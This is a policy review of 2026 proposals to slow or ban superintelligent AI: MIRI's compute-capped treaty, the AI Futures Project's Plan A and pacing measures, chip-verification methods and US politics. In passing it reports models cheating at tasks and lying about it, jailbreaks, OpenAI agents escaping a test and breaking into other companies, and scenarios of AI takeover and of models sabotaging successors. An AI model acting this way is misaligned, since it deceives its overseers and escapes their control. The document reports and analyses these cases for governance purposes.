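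An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until a model performs well. Developers do not write the model's goals into it directly, and nobody can say with certainty why it makes a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar circumstances. Scher and colleagues conclude that present methods cannot reliably give a system the goals its makers want. Training does shape behaviour, however. Most models do roughly what users ask, and researchers can find and activate some of the features inside them. Scher and colleagues respond that users still get past safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and that models cheat at tasks and lie about it despite their developers' efforts. The agents of summer 2026 added worse examples. These cases are good evidence that developers lack dependable control, but weaker evidence about what goals a far more capable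 system would have, because a model that cheats on a test may only be exploiting a badly designed reward.

A superintelligence with the wrong goals would also need the ability to wipe out humanity and some reason to do so. It might act deliberately, for example to stop people from building a rival AI, or people might die as a side effect of its pursuit of goals that took no account of their survival. RAND's researchers would point to resilience, since that is how societies handle most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than any defence, and that there may be a dangerous period even where defenders eventually win. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend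 against. This step in the argument has the least evidence. They give good reasons to expect grave harm, but the conclusion that nobody would survive depends on how capable one imagines a superintelligence to be.

The final premise is that developers will not solve alignment in time and will get no second attempt. Some companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. OpenAI had a team for this but disbanded it, and Anthropic has one. MIRI's authors argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be dangerous before anyone had solved it. Researchers would also need to trust the systems doing the work, or at least keep control of them. The authors concede that the plan might succeed if the field were much more cautious than it is now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

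MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, so their case for the treaty doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance, and all such estimates are opinions. Someone who believes the risk is 10 per cent may still prefer licensing if it would reduce the risk nearly as much with fewer drawbacks. MIRI replies that regulators could not license superintelligence safely because they don't know how to align it either.

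### The limits on training

The treaty would bind governments not to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test a finished model against that definition. Scher and colleagues would like to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they count the calculations used in training instead.

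Governments would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ calculations of further training. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

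DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, three times the proposed maximum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second under the authors' fairly optimistic assumptions. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about six years to train DeepSeek-V3. The last column below extends the authors' figures to DeepSeek-V3.

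| H100 chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to train DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 35 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3.5 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 8.4 hours |

The treaty would require anyone with linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them to run existing models. A smaller cluster could reach the lower threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited one.

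Better algorithms would make all of these limits less effective. In the past, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year with 10²⁴ calculations, just inside the limit. After a little over five years, it would take fewer than 10²², which 16 chips could do in a week without anyone's permission. Progress can also be abrupt. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues admit that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it worked.

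The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would prohibit or monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways of spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited parts. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is American secrecy about nuclear weapons, and they note that the courts have never settled whether the Constitution lets the government impose such secrecy on knowledge that private citizens produce.

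### Enforcement by two governments

The technical body would track chips, run inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its two initial members, each holding a veto. The authors chose them because they lead in AI and because neither could achieve much alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up after perhaps two years if both countries paused without global enforcement. Other countries would have a reason to join, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders.

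A government that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. As drafted, China and the United States, the two states best placed to build superintelligence, could each block inspections of undeclared sites on their own territory. The treaty would partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

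Penalties would begin with tighter monitoring, surrender of hardware and economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a state or company it had credible evidence against, whether or not that state had joined the treaty. These could include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to publish its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, though the United States or China could presumably veto any finding against itself.

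These threats resemble MAIM, the Hendrycks scheme for deterring AI projects by sabotage, but here a government would have inspections and a numerical limit to rely on before it struck. That should reduce the danger of a war over ambiguous signs, at least between members. A country outside the treaty would not have accepted any limit, and might see a strike on its data centres as plain aggression. A member would gain little by leaving. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. But as MIRI acknowledges, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

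### How inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the two governments could verify such limits if a state willing to spend billions tried to cheat. They recommend tracking chips more than looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could trace each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They also estimate how long various checks would take to develop.

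| Check | What it would establish | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras and a registry | Declared chips are where the owner says | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups are not jointly training a large model | Under a year |
| Timed signals between chips and known servers | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work in a trusted data centre | The chips did what the owner declared | 1–5 years |
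| Tamper-proof processors attached to AI chips | What the chips are doing, without exposing secret code | 2–5 years |

If the connections between groups of chips were slow, their owner could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model across the groups. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model. Answering users' questions takes far fewer chips working together, and the text passing in and out amounts to little data. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow links to the outside. This method needs no new chips or access to secret code. But it would hinder some legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow links could defeat it.

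The more advanced checks would intrude less, but they need hardware that both governments trust. For example, a signal can prove a chip's location only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Without such hardware, inspectors would need more physical access or even have to read the code, which governments may guard as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected them to take two to five years. The Institute for Progress has since proposed public spending on verification research.

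Locating existing chips is another difficulty. The authors think intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 H100s fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect trouble below 100. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but in an appendix the authors don't expect governments to finish registering the smallest ones until the second year. That delay may be tolerable for an isolated cluster, which would need about two years to reach the banned level, but not if a state secretly linked many of them.

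Checking compliance with the research ban would be even harder. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, a manageable number. But they admit that a few people with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI and might escape notice.

### What the treaty would cost

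The authors are unusually open about the drawbacks of their treaty, which would give up the American lead in AI, forgo beneficial uses, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They call their numerical thresholds guesses. People could keep the models they have but would go without whatever more capable general models might have discovered, potentially for decades. The authors say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they are not confident it would be long enough. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project prefers a verified slowdown.

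Critics of concentrated power have a strong case against a body that watches researchers, approves training and answers to two governments, one of them authoritarian. Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could abuse such a body, and suggest shared control and narrow legal powers as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology on earth. This argument is in tension with MIRI's main claim that nobody would control a superintelligence built soon, but it may persuade readers who are more optimistic about alignment.

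Delay also weakens the design. The draft concentrates on training because its authors judged in August 2025 that running the models that existed then could do little to advance superintelligence. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments must control its use as well, which would take more invasive monitoring. A treaty signed now would leave stronger models running than the ones they had in mind.

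Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign immediately. In the meantime, they want the United States to start tracking chips, fund research on secure hardware, set up hotlines with China and require AI companies to tell officials about major advances. The two governments could then warn each other of large training runs before accepting any cap. Most of these steps would be worth taking even if no treaty followed.

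### Prohibition in the politics of 2026

In 2025 the authors judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Incidents involving AI agents in summer 2026 brought the idea to Congress. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cited OpenAI's escaped agents and earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell short.

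According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently outlaw any AI that could disempower humanity, or that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second criterion covers AGI as well as superintelligence, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already on sale. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency wrote safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

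Sanders and Casar define the forbidden system by its abilities, so their agency would face the problem that led MIRI to count calculations instead. Their ban would also start in the United States, and MIRI's estimate of a six-month lead suggests that a domestic ban alone could not hold for long. The sponsors would make an international ban the aim of American policy, and Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress unable to agree on much weaker rules.

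Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti's article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), appeared in TIME on 23 September, the day the sponsors released the bill.

FLI, which had organised the 2025 statement, mainly proposed measures that a single country could adopt without waiting for China. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called for licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. It also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. That halt would need much the same checks on research and computing as MIRI's treaty.

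Aguirre was responding to a week of speeches at the United Nations. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, had declared that AI must remain under human control, but President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern it. MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence that Beijing is willing to engage on AI governance. The draft treaty would require much more than a willingness to talk, because China would have to let American inspectors approve training runs in its data centres.

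## The AI Futures Project: a verified slowdown by the United States and China

The AI Futures Project also wants the United States and China to make a deal. But while MIRI would stop work on superintelligence for as long as necessary, perhaps for decades, the AI Futures Project would let companies approach it slowly and in public, and build it around 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads this small non-profit, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He says in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, that he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

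### The warning: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a race to automate AI research might go. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems increasingly do its research. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers* lists the stages as a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent AI researcher. Each speeds up the work more than the one before, so the story gets from the coder to superintelligence within a year. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that a later model is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps using that model and humanity dies out. In the other, the company pulls back and builds a safer system, which leaves a very small group in control of the world's most powerful technology.

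The group regards both endings as disasters. Even if a company aligned its AI, one person or a few people would control the only superintelligences for some months. The group's fear of such concentrated power explains much of what it later recommended.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. The scenario makes clear that the danger depends on research speeding up enormously once AI does it. Anyone who shares Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress will reject that assumption, and the story with it. A story is also not evidence that events will go that way, and each added detail makes the whole less probable.

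### The recommendation: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its answer, *AI 2040*, which its six authors call Plan A. It is also a story, though they offer it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They believe most AI policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of how they would succeed, and they wanted to test their own this way. They compare Plan A with four other plans that the United States might follow, labelled B, C, D and S. Plan S is the kind of treaty that MIRI drafted.

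The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. In its *AI 2040* story, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post.

Each country first declares its chips and data centres, to leave as little "dark compute" as possible, meaning chips that nobody monitors under the agreement. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes the next step as a worldwide halt to new training runs, which inspectors would probably enforce by "inference-only" verification. Companies could still sell their existing models, and inspectors would check that the chips were used only for inference, which means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

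Training resumes after long negotiations, under what the plan calls total research transparency. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to the new plan, describes a joint regulatory regime as its linchpin. Publication is supposed to make cheating easier to spot, since foreign governments and independent researchers can follow the work. It also weakens the motive to race, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that it must then give to every competitor. And it lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or government is alone at the frontier.

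MIRI's treaty would instead forbid anyone to publish better training methods. One objection to the AI Futures Project's launch post was that published algorithms could undermine limits on compute. The objection has some force, because at the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI uses, ten years of progress would cut the computation needed for a given capability about 59,000-fold. Clusters too small for anyone to notice in 2029 could be dangerous well before 2040. Transparency should slow this progress by making it less profitable, but nobody knows by how much. The AI Futures Project also argues that secrets leak anyway. If Chinese companies can already steal American algorithms, publishing them gives away less than it appears to.

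Capabilities then rise in stages over about a decade. In the mid-2030s development halts again for safety research, which can by then use capable and better-aligned AI systems. Companies build superintelligence in 2040.

Throughout this period, each side must be able to undo the other's progress. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", and it involves each side holding kill switches for the other's compute. During a long slowdown, factories keep making chips while companies train less, so if the deal collapsed, a huge stock of spare compute would be ready for a sudden race. If each country can destroy the other's stock, neither gains much by walking out. The idea resembles MAIM, but the two governments would agree to build in the vulnerability, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja rely on threats of sabotage. RAND's case for resilient data centres counts against both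 ideas.

Plan A would still bring rapid change, though slower than the explosion it replaces. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth roughly doubling every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The American government responds to unemployment with a "Citizen's Dividend", according to *A short summary of AI 2040*.

In a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopted it. MIRI considers a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, so it could well find Plan A too risky. Kokotajlo's group would answer that the realistic alternatives are far worse.

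### Could the deal hold?

The plan depends on technology that does not fully exist. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready to deploy. A treaty to halt training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The AI Futures Project similarly says that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time. A halt is therefore possible without mature verification tools, but it would be expensive. The tools matter most for turning the data centres back on, and companies losing revenue every day would press hard for permission to do so.

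Work on the tools is under way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current supplied to a chip can be used to check that the chip is running the declared work. The researchers compare the current with a reference and study what happens when the reference is incomplete or corrupt. A government that wanted to cheat would presumably prefer such a reference.

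Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against committing most technical and political effort to the method Plan A uses first, which checks that nobody is training AI at all. Checking that training stays within agreed restrictions is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Plan A needs both methods. If the harder one were not ready in time, the governments would have to prolong the halt, which would give a secret project more time to succeed, or resume training without adequate checks.

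After the agreement is signed, someone would still have to decide when the halt ends, how far capabilities may rise at each stage, and whether the evidence in the mid-2030s is good enough to proceed. It is hard to see what procedure would settle these questions. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China can each block a decision, but the ban stays in force if they disagree. Deadlock would more easily disrupt a schedule for controlled progress. One government may think a stage is safe while the other thinks it is reckless, or claims to think so because it is behind.

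The group's best answer is to have independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's next steps would be, and to base the limits on those estimates. It points out that an international deal could last for years, which would give both sides time to correct a clumsy procedure. But it concedes that the two governments would find it harder to agree on assessors than the American government would to choose them alone. They would then be arguing about the assessors instead of the limits, which is progress only if both governments accept some experts as honest.

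A government that secretly continued training while its rival held back might gain a decisive lead. Kill switches do little to prevent this, because nobody can switch off a data centre they don't know about. The plan relies on finding nearly all the chips before the halt begins, and on the suspicion that would arise if a group of well-known researchers went missing. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants Washington to be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Plan A makes China a more attractive offer by giving Chinese companies access to American research, which may make Beijing more likely to accept it but Washington less likely to.

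Monitoring on this scale also threatens privacy. Auditors could see how a company uses its compute most directly by tapping the network inside its data centres, which carries the questions and documents of millions of customers. The group admits the problem and says technical measures may reduce it. Plan A has an advantage over MIRI's treaty here because it would mostly oblige companies to publish, whereas MIRI would need inspectors to watch what researchers think about and teach. But Plan A would still create a permanent record of who is computing what, and one of the two governments setting it up already censors its citizens. The group mainly replies that the race leads to a worse concentration of power, which will persuade only readers who expect the race to end as it does in AI 2027.

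### Slowing down at home first

In the story, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project soon doubted that order. In August 2026, a week after employees of AI companies asked Washington to support pacing, its paper *How to pace the US frontier* set out four things the United States could do alone. The paper describes these ideas as tentative, the result of "the better part of a week" of work.

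The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Auditors could check this fairly easily, and companies would keep earning money. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and human engineers could keep making the models cheaper to run.

A longer-lasting rule would fix how companies divide their compute. They might have to use at least 70 per cent for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving no more than 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because much research serves both safety and capability, a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that a company that used its safety allowance to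 improve its models would pay for research that also helped its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5 per cent, small enough to do no harm even if companies misused all of it, and rise once the rules worked. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let chips used to serve customers contribute to the next model.

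As an alternative to fixed shares, the government could let companies use an AI system for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. This would interrupt the loop in which each model helps to build its successor. It would also delay companies' reliance on models clever enough to sabotage their successors or align those successors to themselves. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research, so people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion should object to it less. Auditors would need to recognise when a model was helping with AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

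The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government cap the risk that each company creates. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the cap would limit that chance. In an example with invented numbers, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all programming to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance that it permanently seized control. The cap might lower that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, this works out at roughly 1 per cent per company per month. If the companies' risks were independent and lasted 18 months, the combined chance would be about 42 per cent.

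The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit, but defends it as the best that one country could manage while a rival kept going. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A deeper weakness is that the risk from AI is harder to estimate. Aviation regulators have decades of data from crashes and engineering tests, while an assessor of AI takeover risk has hardly any, and the company under assessment will employ clever people to argue for a lower number. A hostile government could also use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute are harder to abuse because they apply to everyone equally, but they slow progress most at the start, when the danger is smaller, and less near the end, when extra time would be more valuable.

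These measures ask for much less than Plan A. They require no agreement with another country, and companies would publish only their safety research. They also gain less time. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. MIRI's estimate was six months. Either way, a domestic slowdown would be short unless China joined. The AI Futures Project hopes that it would, and notes that the United States could speed up again if it didn't. The group adds that American companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might only give China better ones. If companies used a pause to improve security, the United States could even have a larger lead later.

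The AI Futures Project believes the federal government could impose some limits with almost no preparation, and mentions state governments as possible enforcers. An agency with the power to compel audits would probably need an act of Congress. In the meantime, the group suggests pilot programmes, especially for a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent, which seems worth having even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

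### The call of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Even together, they could not bind their Chinese competitors, which made the upcoming meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping important.

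In *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, doubted that the two leaders would do so but did not rule it out. It said fear of catastrophe had at least put AI at the top of their agenda. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning institute, expected no treaty from the official talks before Xi's visit, but wanted both sides to share their worries about loss of control and begin to discuss ways of moderating the speed of development.

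Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the United States would propose a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system would be useful in an emergency, and governments could build on it. But it would not require either country to declare any chips or train fewer models, so it falls far short of Plan A.

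On 30 September Kokotajlo argued for domestic action before a Senate subcommittee that was investigating the summer's agent incidents. He said companies should disclose much more about their internal activities. METR, the independent evaluator, had been on OpenAI's premises for only six days and could investigate only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to visiting Jurassic Park after a death and not being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted the government to move compute away from automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic were each thought to use around half of their compute for AI research and development, and he suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share.

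He also proposed a test of the company leaders' sincerity. He said they had agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development but had not meaningfully done it. If they did, he argued, progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow, and nobody would need to wonder whether their talk of safety was a bid for favourable regulation. The test is sensible, but outsiders can apply it only if the companies disclose figures on that progress.

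The senators were more interested in who should pay for the damage. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to be liable on the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability would encourage caution about ordinary break-ins, but it would offer little protection against a disaster that left no working courts. The article also reports that senators split over whether slowing down would give China the lead, and that Altman had declined to appear.

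In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. His proposed wait is similar to the AI Futures Project's delay rule, but at most a third as long.

### Counting compute before capping it

In the group's own November proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report regularly how much compute they use for AI research, safety and customers, with independent auditors checking the reports. He argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips depends on such audited reports. For example, if the law forbade a company to use its newest model for research, the company could evade the ban by running the model on unmonitored chips. The auditors would therefore have to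 account for all the chips, even though the rule doesn't mention compute.

Disclosure would require little of Congress, since companies could begin voluntarily and Lifland would only like the government to support the auditors. It differs from Plan A in almost every respect. It covers one country, keeps the research itself secret, and sets no limits, so it would not slow anyone down on its own.

A week later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that capping research on more capable AI at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

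The fuller version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), acknowledges that the ordinary audit would be too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap gives companies a strong reason to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen think that with additional measures auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one that declared 15 per cent for research might be using 21, two-fifths more than the law allowed. That error is tolerable for a cap meant to cut research from more than half of compute, but it would be much less tolerable for the 5 per cent left over under the August proposal.

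### Forecasts that move faster than governments

Between these proposals, the group repeatedly changed its estimate of how much time remained. It now uses two milestones. One is an automated coder, AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. The other is a superhuman AI researcher, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

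Around January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. By April he was moving it earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited faster progress on METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue and programmers' speed as evidence and shortened the forecasts slightly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

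| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027, in the story |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the most bullish) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

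The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November, and the speedup put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027. They then extended the trend in several ways, most of which gave a date in 2027, while one based on Anthropic employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

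The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on evidence from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and a figure near 1.3 would make the change much smaller. The AI Futures Project published in a hurry, said there might be errors, and could not firmly explain why its earlier model had failed. A legislator might reasonably ignore the exact year, but the group's best estimate has moved by years in both directions within eighteen months, so officials have no grounds for assuming that they have until 2030.

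The new forecast conflicts with the timetable in Plan A, where the deal comes just in time in 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the deal would be two years late. Several of the verification tools would also be late, since MIRI's researchers expect secure chips to take two to five years. Lifland and colleagues therefore now want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards, which makes August's stopgap their main demand. Even if Congress imposed the 15 per cent cap in January and it worked as intended, it would delay the intelligence explosion only from 2027 to 2028. The two governments would still have to reach their agreement sooner than Plan A envisaged in July, and probably enforce the first halt by switching off most of their chips.

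## The Institute for Progress: 23 measures to prepare for automated AI research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. The letter had more than 1,200 signers on 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies. Sam Altman then said that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to harden itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

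The signers argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow down together. They wanted those tools to exist in case they were needed. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* endorsed the request and stressed that it did not call for changing the pace now.

On 6 August the Institute for Progress, which generally wants faster innovation, published its response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and an option to pace is a good way to address them. The signers gave no specific justification for any of these, so Fist and colleagues looked for evidence themselves.

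### Testing the letter's claims

They found the most support for the claim about automation. To automate AI research, AI would need to be good at software engineering and have "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. There was less evidence on research taste. In one open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. A simple METR forecasting model projected that AI would do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, while company leaders talked of full automation by 2028.

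It was less clear whether partial automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI, an outside research group, had seen no recent acceleration as of August. Fist and colleagues also allow that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, if chips run short or each new discovery takes more effort than the last.

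Fist and colleagues consider the risks plausible but hard to measure. Faster research could make dangers arrive sooner and leave less time to build defences, especially against biological attacks. Companies' monitoring might fall further behind what their models can do. A company might also keep for itself a model far better than anything the public can buy, and gain great economic or political power from it. They cite historical precedents for companies abusing power, including the Dutch East India Company, which killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. These precedents are not evidence that automated research would give a company that much power.

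The Institute for Progress calls "pacing" vague because the term could cover many policies, some of them costly. But it also considers having no plan dangerous. If something went badly wrong, a frightened public might demand a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres, which would block useful AI along with the risky kind.

### Why experts disagree about automated research

Much of this analysis draws on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for researchers, officials and forecasters. Saif Khan co-wrote both reports, so they are not independent of each other. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

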